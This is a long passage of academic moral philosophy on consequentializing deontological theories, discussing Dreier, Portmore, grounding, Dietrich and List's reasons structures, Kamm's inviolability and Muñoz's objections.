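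The conflict also affects the Compelling Idea. If a good outcome is just a choice-worthy one, then "it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome" means that it is always permissible to choose what is most worthy of choice. Nobody could deny this, including defenders of rival theories, so it can't be what draws people to consequentialism over those theories.

Schroeder thinks that Dreier overlooked the conflict, since Dreier also tries to defend the Compelling Idea against Mark Schroeder's complaint that "good-relative-to" has no clear connection with "good". Dreier does need to answer the complaint. If consequentialists by definition maximize the good, and good-relative-to-Abe isn't a kind of goodness, then the theory built from Abe's ranking isn't a consequentialist counterpart, and the first premise fails. But Dreier only has to show that we could reasonably call Abe's ranking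 a ranking of goodness, even if this means revising how we use the word. Portmore, by contrast, has to show that the ranking keeps whatever made the best outcome seem worth pursuing. He also has to show that two theories with all the same verdicts can still be different theories, since otherwise he can't claim that the counterpart is an improvement.

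## How the same verdicts can have different explanations

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Suppose the gods love every pious act and no others, and that this could not have been otherwise. Someone who knew this could correctly sort every possible act into pious and impious, but still couldn't tell Socrates whether the love explains the piety or the piety explains the love.

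A Kantian theory and its consequentialist counterpart agree on every verdict, so in every possible world, any act that has the Kantian's right-maker also has the consequentialist's. If that is all there is to know about how the two right-makers are related, Dreier can call the theories one theory in two notations. But if one right-maker explains why an act is right and the other merely accompanies it, the theories disagree about the explanation.

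### What "because" adds to "if and only if"

Philosophers call the one-way relation that Socrates was asking about *grounding*. Berker (2018), in *The Unity of Grounding*, treats these as four ways of making the same claim:

- an act is pious because the gods love it;
- it is pious in virtue of the gods' loving it;
- the gods' loving it makes it the case that it is pious;
- the fact that the gods love it grounds the fact that it is pious.

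The current use of the word "grounding" owes most to Kit Fine, whose work on it dates from 2001. Berker thinks the notion is "no more and no less obscure than the word 'because'". In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, he notes that we use it whenever we say something like "He can't legally vote because he's only eight years old." Given the law, the boy's lack of a vote consists in his being eight. His age doesn't cause it the way a flat tyre causes a late arrival.

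Many twentieth-century philosophers tried to replace this notion with *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Fine's best-known example, Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates, shows why this isn't enough. The set exists in exactly the possible worlds where Socrates does, so each supervenes on the other. Yet it seems clear that the set exists because Socrates exists, not the other way round.

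Grounding isn't just supervenience that runs in one direction. The existence of Socrates and the existence of the set containing only him supervene on each other, but his existence grounds the set's and not the reverse. As Berker notes, the one-way proposal does avoid the common objection that grounding has a direction and supervenience doesn't.

Mark Greenberg and Gideon Rosen give an example closer to ethics. Legal positivists think that social facts alone, such as what a legislature voted for, make something the law. Their opponents think that moral facts contribute too. Suppose, as many philosophers do, that the basic moral facts are the same in every possible world. Then any two societies with the same social facts also have the same basic moral facts, so both sides can hold that these societies have the same law. A positivist and an opponent could therefore agree about what the law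 is in every possible society and still disagree about what makes it the law.

Moral principles also come in both forms. The Principle of Utility might be the claim that, necessarily, an act is required if and only if it maximizes happiness, or the claim that an act is required if and only if, *and because*, it maximizes happiness. Berker says that authors often write the first and mean the second, which must be right. A believer who thinks that acts are required because God wills them, and that God always wills the greatest happiness, could accept the version without "because", but utilitarians would not consider her a utilitarian.

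### The Kantian and her counterpart

Suppose Abe is considering whether to lie. The Kantian thinks lying would be wrong because it would fail to treat someone as an end in herself, and the consequentialist counterpart thinks it would be wrong because it would have a lower-ranked outcome than telling the truth. Both accept that an act treats people as ends if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

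This perfect match can look like evidence for Dreier. If neither feature ever occurs without the other in any possible world, the simplest explanation may be that they are one feature under two descriptions. Baumann considers this argument in *Going Algorithmic* and replies that it begs the question, since anyone who believes in grounding already thinks that distinct features can necessarily occur together. A more ordinary explanation is that the consequentializer chose the ranking to produce the match.

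The Kantian can agree that Abe's lie would have a low-ranked outcome, but say that it ranks low because the lie is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 took this view of promises. They argued that even if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. The consequentialist thinks that the badness explains the wrongness. These explanations can't both be right, just as the gods can't love acts for being pious if the acts are pious only because the gods love them.

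We can use the Footian Procedure to find the ranking of outcomes, just as we often work backwards from an effect to its cause. But if an outcome ranks high *because* the act is permissible, its rank can't explain why the act is permissible. A consequentialist who wants to explain verdicts has to base the ranking on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows the ranking to depend on anything except the deontic status of the acts being compared, including whether the agent treats somebody as a mere means.

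The Kantian and her consequentialist counterpart may both begin with disrespect. For the Kantian, the disrespect makes the lie wrong, and any low ranking of the outcome comes afterwards. For the consequentialist, the disrespect makes the outcome rank low, and the low ranking makes the lie wrong. They then disagree only about whether the ranking comes before or after the wrongness in the explanation. This disagreement is much narrower than the one textbooks describe between Kant and Bentham, and it is harder to see why it matters.

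### Which features matter, and how they weigh

To compare explanations as well as verdicts, it helps to have a way of writing a theory down that includes both. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, provide one. Much as in Brown's model, a *rightness function*, R, gives the permissible options in each situation of choice, or *context*, K. Dietrich and List then represent the theory's explanation of those verdicts by a *reasons structure*, which has two parts:

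- a *relevance function*, N, which gives the set of features that matter morally in each context;
- a *weighing relation*, written ⊵, which holds between two sets of features when the first weighs at least as much as the second.

To find out what is permissible in a context, we take each available option *x* and ignore all its features except the relevant ones. Call the set that remains N(*x*, K). An option is permissible if its set weighs at least as much as the set belonging to every available option:

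R(K) = every available *x* such that N(*x*, K) ⊵ N(*y*, K) for all available *y*

Dietrich and List apply this to a story Bernard Williams told in 1973. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by called Jim will kill the other one. For someone who only wants to minimize deaths, the relevant features are all of the form "the number of deaths is *n*", and smaller numbers outweigh larger ones. Accepting has the feature "one death" and refusing has "ten deaths", so Jim must accept.

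Dietrich and List represent a prohibition on killing by adding the feature "the chooser kills someone" and ranking any set that contains it below any set that doesn't. Accepting now has the set {one death, the chooser kills someone}, while refusing has {ten deaths}, so Jim must refuse. The same ranking implies that the captain must not kill the ten, because when he is the chooser, killing them has the set {ten deaths, the chooser kills someone}.

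An option has the feature "one death" whoever is choosing, but whether it has the feature "the chooser kills someone" depends on the context. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if none of its relevant features depend on the context. By that standard, the prohibition has no consequentialist counterpart and the Deontic Equivalence Thesis is false. They acknowledge that Dreier and Portmore use a looser standard, which also allows features that depend on the agent, but they use a case from Amartya Sen to argue that even this standard doesn't cover every plausible theory.

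At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece on the plate, you may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, you may take only the small one. No single ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to tie and the second requires the small one to rank higher.

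A consequentializer will reply that the outcome includes which other pieces are on offer. Taking the medium piece when a bigger one is available is then a different outcome from taking it when it is the biggest, and the two can have different ranks. Dietrich and List prove that describing options this finely can reproduce any set of verdicts. So the thesis holds if outcomes include everything that would be the case. But Dietrich and List object that such a ranking only restates the verdicts. If a guest asks why he shouldn't take the medium piece, telling him that taking the small one ranks higher doesn't explain what is better about it, but telling him that it isn't greedy does.

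### Two structures for one set of verdicts

Different reasons structures can have the same rightness function. Dietrich and List's clearest example is ethical egoism, which holds that only the agent's own good counts. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose between *x*, which leaves Ann with 5 units of welfare and Ben with 1, and *y*, which leaves Ann with 3 and Ben with 9. We can state the egoist's reasons in terms of named people or in terms of whoever is choosing, and in both versions more welfare outweighs less.

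| Who chooses | Relevant features, by name | Relevant features, by role | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | *x*: Ann has 5; *y*: Ann has 3 | *x*: the chooser has 5; *y*: the chooser has 3 | *x* |
| Ben | *x*: Ben has 1; *y*: Ben has 9 | *x*: the chooser has 1; *y*: the chooser has 9 | *y* |

The two versions give the same verdicts whatever numbers we use. But by Dietrich and List's definition, the version with names is consequentialist, since Ann has 5 under option *x* whoever chooses it, and the version with roles is non-consequentialist. The version with names also makes different things matter for different people, while the version with roles makes the same thing matter for everyone.

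It would be odd, though, for egoists to split into two schools over whether to state their theory with roles or with names. The two versions perhaps differ slightly, since the one with roles gives Ann and Ben the same reason for their choices and the one with names gives them different reasons. But this looks much more like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit than the difference between Kant and Bentham. So two reasons structures can differ without providing rival explanations. Baumann makes the related criticism that Dietrich and List say little about why the explanations they distinguish should be incompatible. We need a way to tell which differences in structure are real disagreements.

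### Changing a background belief

One way to tell the explanations apart is to change something a theorist believes and see whether her verdicts change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a theological voluntarist, who holds that accordance with God's will is what makes an act right. She also believes that God is perfectly good and therefore wills each of us to produce as much happiness as possible, so she agrees with a utilitarian about every act. If one way of spending a legacy would produce 15 units of happiness and another would produce 10, both choose the first. But in Dietrich and List's terms, the only feature of an act that is relevant for her is that God wills it, while the relevant features for the utilitarian are amounts of happiness.

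Suppose somebody convinces both the voluntarist and the utilitarian that God isn't good, and even wills us to torture children for fun. The voluntarist would have to conclude that torturing children for fun is right. The utilitarian would change their view of God but not their moral views. This is a large difference, and not just a matter of vocabulary. The egoists don't differ like this, because they will revise their verdicts in the same way whatever we tell them about Ann, Ben or who is choosing.

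Dreier has a reasonable reply. If God could have willed cruelty, there is a possible world where the voluntarist and the utilitarian give different verdicts. Their theories were therefore never equivalent in the sense the Extensionality Thesis requires, and the example doesn't count against it. If instead God is good in every possible world, the theories are equivalent, but the test then depends on what would be right in an impossible situation, and it is unclear why a theory's verdict about that should matter.

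The test matters because people often don't know what is impossible. Mathematicians sensibly ask what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though, if it is true, it couldn't have been false. Similarly, a believer who starts to doubt God's goodness needs to know which of her moral views depended on it. The test is about how a person should revise her beliefs, and two people can revise differently even if one of the revisions could never match the facts. Still, Dreier can fairly point out that this is evidence about the theorists' reasoning. To infer a difference in what makes acts right, we have to assume that their reasoning follows what each takes the right-maker to be.

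Whether the Kantian and a close consequentialist counterpart still agree after a change of belief depends on which belief changes. Suppose the counterpart ranks outcomes by the disrespect they contain, and both become convinced that it isn't disrespectful to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Both will stop calling that lie wrong. Their verdicts will differ only if we change a belief about the ranking itself. If an argument persuaded them that outcomes containing disrespect rank no lower than others, the consequentialist would have to stop objecting to disrespectful acts. The Kantian would still object, since she never based her objection on the ranking.

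### Whom Abe has wronged

If Abe breaks his promise to give his friend a lift to the airport, his act is wrong, but it also wrongs her, and he owes her an apology. A deontologist can explain this by saying that he made the promise to her. On the counterpart theory, his act is wrong because it leads to an outcome that ranks low relative to Abe. That explanation includes Abe but not his friend, so it seems to leave out the person with the complaint.

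However, asking whether Abe ought to apologize to her can't distinguish the two theories, because apologizing is an act. If the deontologist thinks he ought to apologize to his friend and nobody else, the counterpart theory will give the same verdict, since the consequentializer ranks that outcome too. Any difference must concern whether he wronged her, which isn't a verdict on an act. A theory could imply that Abe acted wrongly and that he ought to apologize to his friend without implying anything about whom he wronged, but then it would be hard to see why he ought to apologize to her in particular.

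Christopher Howard made a similar objection in 2021. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Many people think killing her would be wrong, and that this has to do with her value, which gives you reason not to treat her as a mere means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Howard argues that a consequentialist must instead explain the wrongness by your preference for an outcome in which your own hands are clean, which sounds self-indulgent.

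The entry calls it a fallacy to infer that, because the wrongness has its source in the victim's value, it isn't also due to how you should rank the outcomes. Her value might explain the ranking, and the ranking might explain the wrongness. This seems a good answer to the charge that consequentialists must leave the victim out, but it puts her one step further from the wrongness. If asked what was wrong with what you did to her, the Kantian can simply say that you used her as a mere means, while the consequentialist has to add that this made the outcome rank lower for you. Some people will find the addition harmless and others will think it gets her complaint wrong, and the argument about whom you wronged gives neither side much to persuade the other with.

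### A status that no act can change

Frances Kamm thinks that constraints reflect the *inviolability* of persons. S. Andrew Schroeder explains this as the status of a creature that nobody may violate. Oddly, he points out, we can cause or prevent someone's violation, but nothing we do affects whether she is inviolable.

In the mafia case, there is one violation if you kill the sixth person and five if you refuse. All six people are inviolable either way, so their status can't make one outcome better than the other. The outcomes differ in the number of violations and who commits them, so a consequentializer has to rank them by those differences. As Schroeder says, assigning disvalue to violations isn't the same as valuing inviolability. Kamm herself calls inviolability a "non-consequential value".

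Inviolability doesn't distinguish between your two acts either, since the six people have it whichever you do. Kamm's theory also needs the fact that killing the sixth person would violate her. This isn't a problem for the theory. Berker explains the difference between full and partial grounds with the example of a ball. Being crimson is enough by itself to make the ball red, so it is a full ground of the ball's redness. It is only a partial ground of the ball's being both red and round, which also depends on the ball's shape. Likewise, in Kamm's theory, the victim's status and the nature of the act together make the killing wrong.

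A consequentialist might also try to use both parts, by saying that your killing the sixth person ranks so low because she is inviolable. But inviolability, as Schroeder defines it, is a fact about what is permissible. If it explains the ranking, and the ranking explains what is permissible, the explanation is circular. The consequentialist would have to appeal instead to whatever makes people inviolable, such as their capacity to reason. Kamm might want to do the same, since saying that killing someone is wrong because nobody may kill her isn't very informative.

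Kamm and the consequentialist may be answering different questions. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* separates explaining why a particular act was wrong, such as my lying to you about last night, from explaining why lying is wrong in general, and suggests that the two kinds of explanation might not work in the same way. Kamm's proposal is most naturally read as explaining why there is any constraint on killing. A consequentialist could accept that explanation and still use the ranking to explain particular cases. But this would be a large concession for a consequentialist, because she would be admitting that something other than a ranking explains why the constraint exists.

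### Restating the explanation as well

Dreier's general reply is that if the consequentializer can restate a theory's verdicts, she can restate its explanations too. Suppose a Kantian says that an act is wrong because it shows disrespect for someone. The consequentializer can say that it is wrong because its bad outcome includes having shown disrespect for someone. If calling an outcome "bad" means only that we shouldn't choose it, as Dreier thinks, the consequentializer has added nothing that the Kantian could object to.

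The reply is fairly convincing for disrespect. An act that shows disrespect does have an outcome in which someone has shown it, and it is difficult to care about only one of them. Baumann thinks the reply loses its appeal when applied to Kamm's view, because it makes the wrongness come from an outcome, whereas Kamm says it comes from the person. Dreier could still say that the killing is wrong because its outcome includes your having violated an inviolable person, an explanation that does mention her status.

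But Dreier has not shown that Kamm's explanation and a consequentialist one are the same. If the words about the outcome explain nothing, the restated explanation is just Kamm's with a remark about outcomes attached. She could accept it, and so could anyone who agreed with her about inviolability, but it would no longer be an explanation in terms of how outcomes rank. If the words do explain something, the restated explanation includes a claim that Kamm rejects, that the ranking helps to make the killing wrong.

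Another difficulty doesn't depend on Kamm. We can restate both explanations in terms of outcomes. The voluntarist then says an act is wrong because its bad outcome includes having defied God, and the utilitarian says it is wrong because its bad outcome includes the lost happiness. If God is necessarily good, the two theories still agree on every verdict. But a believer who loses faith in God's goodness will revise only one of the explanations. The disagreement therefore remains, but it is now about how to describe the outcome.

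The Extensionality Thesis implies that there is no disagreement left to move, so a successful restatement doesn't support it. At most, a restatement shows that a Kantian and one particular consequentialist can share an explanation. They would then be allies because they agree about what matters, not merely because their verdicts match. Dreier can still appeal to his claim that only the "active ingredients" count, but disrespect and defiance of God are different ingredients. If he says that the difference is unimportant whenever the verdicts agree, he is repeating the thesis, as Baumann also concludes.

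### What a sceptic about grounding can still say

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about which of two inseparable features explains the other. The metaphysician Jessica Wilson doubts grounding for a reason unrelated to ethics. She accepts many specific kinds of dependence, such as that of a whole on its parts, but thinks that grouping them under one name gains nothing. Berker replies that her case is weakest in ethics, where we seem unable even to ask whether the good comes before the right without some general notion of "because". Fine believes in grounding but thinks that ethics has its own variety of it. Neither Wilson's view nor Fine's would help Dreier, because the Kantian needs only some one-way dependence of rightness on respect, whether or not it is the same relation that connects Socrates to the set containing only him.

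A more thorough sceptic would take the position that Schroeder suggested for Dreier, on which there are no moral facts beyond the verdicts. Dietrich and List compare this with instrumentalism about science, the view that a theory only needs to fit the observations and that its talk of unobservable things is just a useful device. The position is consistent, and no example about gods or airport lifts will refute it, because the sceptic can treat our reactions to the examples as facts about us. But she has to say that Socrates' question has no answer, and that a utilitarian and a voluntarist who agree on every act have nothing left to discuss. She also can't use Dreier's talk of active ingredients, which he defines as features that "contribute to the verdict". If one feature contributes to a verdict and another that always accompanies it doesn't, then the verdict holds because of the first and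 not the second, which is the kind of further fact she denies.

A sceptic with narrower doubts is harder to answer. She can accept grounding, agree that Socrates asked a good question, and concede that the voluntarist and the utilitarian really disagree. But she doubts that the closest counterparts do, such as the Kantian and the consequentialist who ranks outcomes by how much disrespect they contain. Both explain the act's wrongness by the disrespect, and they differ only over whether the explanation passes through a ranking of outcomes. The sceptic asks what that ranking is, if it isn't just the disrespect or the wrongness under another name.

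## Portmore's view that reasons to prefer outcomes explain rightness

Douglas Portmore answers the sceptic by ranking outcomes according to what the agent ought to prefer. Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise over the one in which he breaks it, and on Portmore's view this is why he ought to keep it.

Portmore defends the first premise of Dreier's argument, the Deontic Equivalence Thesis, but rejects the second. Philosophers often group Portmore with Dreier because both defend that thesis. Portmore argued in a 2007 paper that we can consequentialize any plausible theory, but he also wrote there, in a passage S. Andrew Schroeder quotes, that moral theories "provide different competing rationales" for their verdicts. So he thinks a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as another theory is still its rival.

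Unlike Dreier, Portmore therefore needs a reason to favour the consequentialist theory if several rivals can give the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that we could just as easily "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness. Portmore wrote that entry, so its "earnest" consequentializing is his own position. It aims at a better theory and not just a new notation.

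### What an agent ought to prefer

Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, states his view in two parts. First, an act is permissible if and only if there is no available alternative whose prospect the agent ought to prefer. An act's *prospect* is the set of outcomes it might have, each with its probability, so if only one outcome is possible, the prospect is just that outcome. Second, the lack of a preferable alternative is the most fundamental feature that makes a permissible act permissible. (His full theory uses two rankings, to make room for acts beyond duty, but one is enough here.)

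Portmore ranks outcomes by how much we have reason to prefer them, because the outcome we ought to prefer isn't always the best one. If either his daughter or a stranger will be saved, he thinks he ought to prefer that it be his daughter, even if saving the stranger would be slightly better from an impartial point of view. This ranking also lets him explain what utilitarians and egoists share, since both think we should bring about the outcome we ought to prefer but disagree about which outcome that is.

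"Ought to prefer" also differs in meaning from "ought to do". Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says, many of us would judge that I ought to prefer that he save my child's group, even though he ought to save the larger one. We can therefore make judgments about preferences without first deciding which act is right.

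The second part of Portmore's view is the controversial one. In 2010 Benjamin Sachs pointed out that deontologists can adopt the consequentializer's ranking. A deontologist can say that Abe ought to prefer to keep his promise, and even that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one ought to prefer. She then agrees with Portmore about every act and the ranking of every outcome. But she denies that the act is right *because* of the preference, so Portmore has to defend that claim in particular.

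### From aims to reasons

His main argument starts from what it is to act:

1. Whenever we act intentionally, we aim at making the world go a certain way.
2. So our reasons for doing an act come from our reasons for wanting the world to go as the act would make it go.
3. An act's deontic status depends on the reasons for and against doing it.
4. So its deontic status depends on our reasons for preferring its outcome to the alternatives.

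The second step is the *teleological conception of reasons*. Hurley notes in his review of Portmore's 2011 book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, that this makes a conception of practical reason, rather than a theory of value, central to consequentialism.

The first step is hard to deny, because Portmore understands aims very broadly. Someone can run with no aim except to run, and Abe can keep his promise with no aim except to keep it. But the broader the notion of an aim, the less the first step supports the second. If Abe aims only to keep his promise, his reason may be that he made it, not that he wants a world in which he has kept it.

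A reader made a similar point in the comments on Portmore's 2022 blog post *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*. We say that we give to charity *in order to* do some good, but that we picked a friend up from the airport *because* we promised to. The first reason is a future result, while the second is something already settled. Portmore replied that he didn't have a good grasp of the distinction, and found talk of an act "fitting the situation" too metaphorical.

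Portmore has a better reply in his paper, which he takes from Allen Wood's reading of Kant. We need reasons for our ends as well as for our acts. Abe's promise can be his reason for adopting the end of keeping his word, and that end then gives him a reason to drive to the airport. So the promise still counts, but only because it affects what Abe ought to want.

Portmore hasn't shown that every reason for action must derive from reasons to prefer outcomes. In his 2011 book he wrote that it is "only natural to suppose" so. S. Andrew Schroeder observes that many of Portmore's replies to critics of the teleological conception come down to differences in intuition, and that Portmore admits his argument for it isn't decisive.

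Portmore's second argument appeals to simplicity and depends less on a view of what action is. He thinks that even people who believe in side constraints should accept that we ought to have certain ends, such as keeping our promises and saving lives, and that other things being equal we should do what best achieves them. Otherwise they couldn't explain why we ought to save a life when no constraint is at stake. But if giving these ends the right weights produces the right verdicts, we don't need constraints as well. For example, we should break a promise to help a friend move if doing so would save somebody's limb or prevent a thousand comparable breaches. Someone who believes in constraints has to list these cases as exceptions, while someone who weighs ends can say that the other ends matter more.

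This is an advantage only if we can find the weights without relying on the constraint. If we decide how much Abe should care about his own promises by asking when he may break them, the constraint still explains the verdicts.

### Adjusting preferences and verdicts together

Portmore answers with a method he calls the *Coherentist Procedure*. We start with two sets of judgments, one about which outcomes an agent ought to prefer and one about which acts are morally better. We hold fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher. Where the judgments conflict with this principle, we revise one set or the other in light of everything else we believe, until they all fit together. In the Footian Procedure, by contrast, we read the ranking off the target theory's verdicts.

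The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a parent whose daughter is wanted by the police. Suppose the target theory implies that it would be morally better to turn her in, but we think the parent ought to prefer the outcome in which she stays free. Someone following the Footian Procedure would rank turning her in higher, however odd that preference seemed. On Portmore's method, we have to decide either that the parent ought to prefer that she face justice after all, or that turning her in isn't morally better. If we decide the latter, the new theory no longer agrees with its target. Portmore can accept this because he wants the most plausible theory and not a perfect copy, but Dreier can't, since his argument only applies to theories that agree on every verdict.

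The method also lets the consequentialist support the ranking in Abe's case. Until now, the only reason for counting Abe's own breach as minus 3 was that it produced the deontologist's verdict. Portmore gives a different reason, which he credits to Bernard Williams: people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs, so it makes sense that he should also mind it more.

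But the method holds fixed a principle that many deontologists reject. As S. Andrew Schroeder points out, someone with firm convictions about both acts and preferences may be unable to reconcile them. She could then give up the principle that links them instead of either conviction. Suppose I am the lifeguard instead of Sergio, and my job requires me to rescue the larger group. Many people would say that I ought to save the larger group, but that I should also desperately prefer, as any parent should, that my child's group had lived instead. Portmore has to say that one of these judgments is mistaken. Perhaps one is, but someone who holds both doesn't seem confused.

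### Whether the preference or the wrongness comes first

Carritt and Ross thought that a broken promise is bad only because it is wrong. The corresponding objection to Portmore is that Abe should prefer to keep his promise only because breaking it would be wrong.

Portmore replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that his opponents, not he, have the order of explanation backwards. He argues that an act's status depends on the reasons for doing it, which in turn depend on the reasons for preferring its outcome. This restates the teleological conception, so it will persuade only people who already accept that conception.

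Portmore's view gets better support from his example of someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to save a life. She was right to break it, but he thinks she should still regret having had to. If so, her reason for wanting to keep the promise can't be that breaking it was wrong, because it wasn't. Portmore uses the example to show that everybody should count keeping promises among their ends, but it also counts against Carritt and Ross. Ross could respond that she had a genuine duty to keep the promise, which a more important duty outweighed, and that her regret is about the outweighed duty, so duty still comes before preference.

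Portmore's appeal to special responsibility is more exposed to the objection. We ordinarily blame people for acting wrongly. Suppose Abe should blame himself for breaking his promise because breaking it would be wrong, and should prefer to keep it because he would be to blame for breaking it. Then the preference can't also explain why breaking it is wrong. Portmore needs a sense in which Abe is responsible for his own promises that doesn't already assume that breaking them is wrong. It might be enough that Abe is the one who keeps or breaks his own promises, while Bert and Carl keep or break theirs. This is only a fact about who does what, but it is less obvious why it should matter so much to Abe.

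### What "good relative to me" means

Mark Schroeder argued against an earlier version of Portmore's view in *Not So Promising After All* (2006). In 2005 Portmore had suggested that "good" works like "I" or "here", so its reference depends on who is speaking. Franz, Hans and Jens, the three would-be murderers, can then each truly say both "It is worse for me to commit a murder than for the other two to commit murders" and "It is always permissible for me to bring about the most good." This seems to respect the constraint on murder without giving up the Compelling Idea.

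But the Compelling Idea is that it is always permissible for *anyone* to bring about the most good, and Schroeder shows that this doesn't follow. Everyone who says "I am here now" speaks truly, but it isn't true that everyone is here now. Suppose Hans could prevent Franz and Jens from each committing a murder by committing one himself. Franz accepts the constraint, so he thinks Hans ought to refrain. Yet in Franz's sense of "worse", murders by himself and Jens are worse than one by Hans. So Franz has to say Hans may not bring about the best outcome, which contradicts the Compelling Idea. Hans must say the same about Jens, and nobody who applies the constraint to other people can accept the idea.

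By 2007 Portmore had stopped using "good" and instead spoke of what the agent has most reason to desire. This removes the contradiction, because Franz can consistently say that Hans ought to prefer the outcome in which Hans commits no murder and that Franz ought to prefer a different one. It also answers Schroeder's better-known complaint, from 2007, that nobody has an ordinary understanding of "good-relative-to", since we ordinarily understand that a father has special reason to prefer that his own child is safe.

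Emet argues, however, that people wanted to base morality on the good because they thought they understood the good and could see why it mattered. If we instead base it on preferences that may have nothing to do with how good the outcomes are, we need to explain where those preferences come from. The father's preference comes from his relationship with his child. But if you could save five strangers by killing a sixth, you have no such relationship with any of them, so why should you prefer five people being killed by someone else to killing one yourself?

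### Clean hands

Emet rejects several answers. The reason can't be self-interest, because killing someone is sometimes very much in a person's interest. It also can't be that our own deeds deserve special concern, since we don't think this about good deeds. Suppose that either you or Jane could help John, a stranger to both of you, and Jane would do it slightly better. If you insisted on helping him yourself, you would be what Emet calls a "glory-monger". It seems just as self-centred to think that your own wrongdoing deserves far more disfavour than anyone else's.

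Emet thinks the victim's claim on you not to kill her is what really explains why killing her is wrong. That claim is about what you do, and she has no claim on what you prefer, because your preferences are generally none of her business. Christopher Howard makes a similar objection when he complains that a preference for clean hands is self-indulgent.

Portmore's response is a theory that he calls *Kantsequentialism*, a name he borrows from a class handout by Richard Arneson. It combines his account of right-makers with a largely Kantian account of what matters. Portmore derives the ban on killing the sixth person in four steps:

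1. She is a person, and so has a worth that calls for respect.
2. Because you owe her respect, you ought to make it one of your ends not to treat her as a mere means.
3. Because this end generally has priority over your others, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her to save the five.
4. Because you ought to prefer that outcome, killing her is wrong.

Roughly, you treat someone as a mere means if you use them without their free and informed consent and they could reasonably refuse it. If you inflict a severe headache on Juan to spare several other people a mild one, you treat him as a mere means. If you do it to save their lives, you probably don't, because he has so much less at stake that he can't reasonably refuse.

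Portmore therefore traces the preference that Emet found mysterious to the victim's worth. He denies that it is a wish to avoid being a wrongdoer, and adapts one of Emet's examples to show this. You and Yasmin each have two cubic centimetres of a slow-acting poison, and one is enough to kill. You give both of yours to Valentino, while Yasmin gives one to Vladimir and one to Vasily. You then obtain two cubic centimetres of antidote, which is enough either for Valentino alone or for both of Yasmin's victims. If your own wrongdoing were what mattered, you would have to save Valentino to avoid becoming a murderer. According to Portmore, you may be required to save the other two. You have already treated Valentino as a mere means, and nothing you do now can change that, so the end of not using people gives you no reason to favour him.

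Portmore gives the same answer to a case from Frances Kamm, in which a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it. Kamm thinks that a theory focused on the agent implies that the man should shoot, since he would then have killed one person instead of five. Portmore's answer is that the man already treated the five as mere means when he planted the bomb, and would be treating a sixth person that way if he shot the bystander.

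These replies work well against the charge of self-indulgence. Hammerton (2025), in *Constraints without tears for consequentialists*, also defends agent-relative consequentialism against Howard, whose objection he thinks rests on a misunderstanding of how such theories are built. Emet's other point is harder to answer. Even if the victim's worth *can* affect what you ought to do by affecting what you ought to prefer, it is unclear why it would do so indirectly. Portmore himself says that respecting people involves being disposed not to use them as mere means, so respect seems to lead directly to leaving her alone, without depending on what you ought to prefer.

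Portmore explains wrongness through the outcomes we ought to prefer because using someone as a mere means isn't always wrong. If murdering one person were the only way to prevent millions of other murders, he thinks it would be permissible. So the fact that an act uses someone can't be what ultimately makes it wrong. We have to compare everything at stake, and he thinks that comparison determines which outcome we ought to prefer.

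But someone who isn't a consequentialist can make the same comparison. Ross would say that your reason not to kill her usually outweighs your reason to save the others, but might not if there were millions of them. Portmore says that weighing reasons and weighing ends seem to be "merely two different ways of talking about the same phenomenon", which is close to Dreier's view. If this is right, then Portmore and a follower of Ross who assign the same weights may differ only in wording, although Portmore classifies Ross's theory as non-consequentialist. He defends the remark by saying that a reason to do something just is a fact about the ends it would further. But this defence assumes the teleological conception of reasons, which followers of Ross do not accept.

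### Acting and producing

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that anyone who consequentializes a ban on killing loses their reason for being a consequentialist. His main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it would be for the best if the wind blew him off, but that it would be wrong to push him. Since pushing him leads to fewer deaths, the consequentializer has to say that the act of killing is itself bad enough to make the outcome worse.

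The first of Muñoz's two premises is that the Compelling Idea is compelling only if to act *is* to produce an outcome. He compares acting with believing. If a despot offered you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, believing it might have excellent results, but few of us think those results would justify the belief. Beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, so a bribe is the wrong kind of reason for one. If an act can also be a response to the facts, such as a promise you have made or a right somebody has, it could be wrong despite having the best outcome.

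The second premise is that if killing is worse than letting die, acting can't simply be producing outcomes. Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth vanish. In the other, all six are about to vanish, and he can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. The effects are the same in both cases, since one person is gone and five remain, but he has killed somebody only in the first. Counting the killing as part of the first outcome doesn't explain this difference, because that outcome includes a killing only if the two acts already differ in something besides their effects.

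Portmore can reject the picture of action that Muñoz attributes to him. His argument requires every intentional act to have an aim, but it doesn't require an act to be merely the production of an outcome. He can agree that killing differs from letting die because of the situation the villain is responding to, and say that this difference affects what the villain ought to prefer. According to Muñoz, Portmore thinks that killing the one is worse because it disrespects the victim. Muñoz replies that it is disrespectful only because it is a killing to which the victim didn't consent, so Portmore's explanation still depends on the distinction between killing and letting die.

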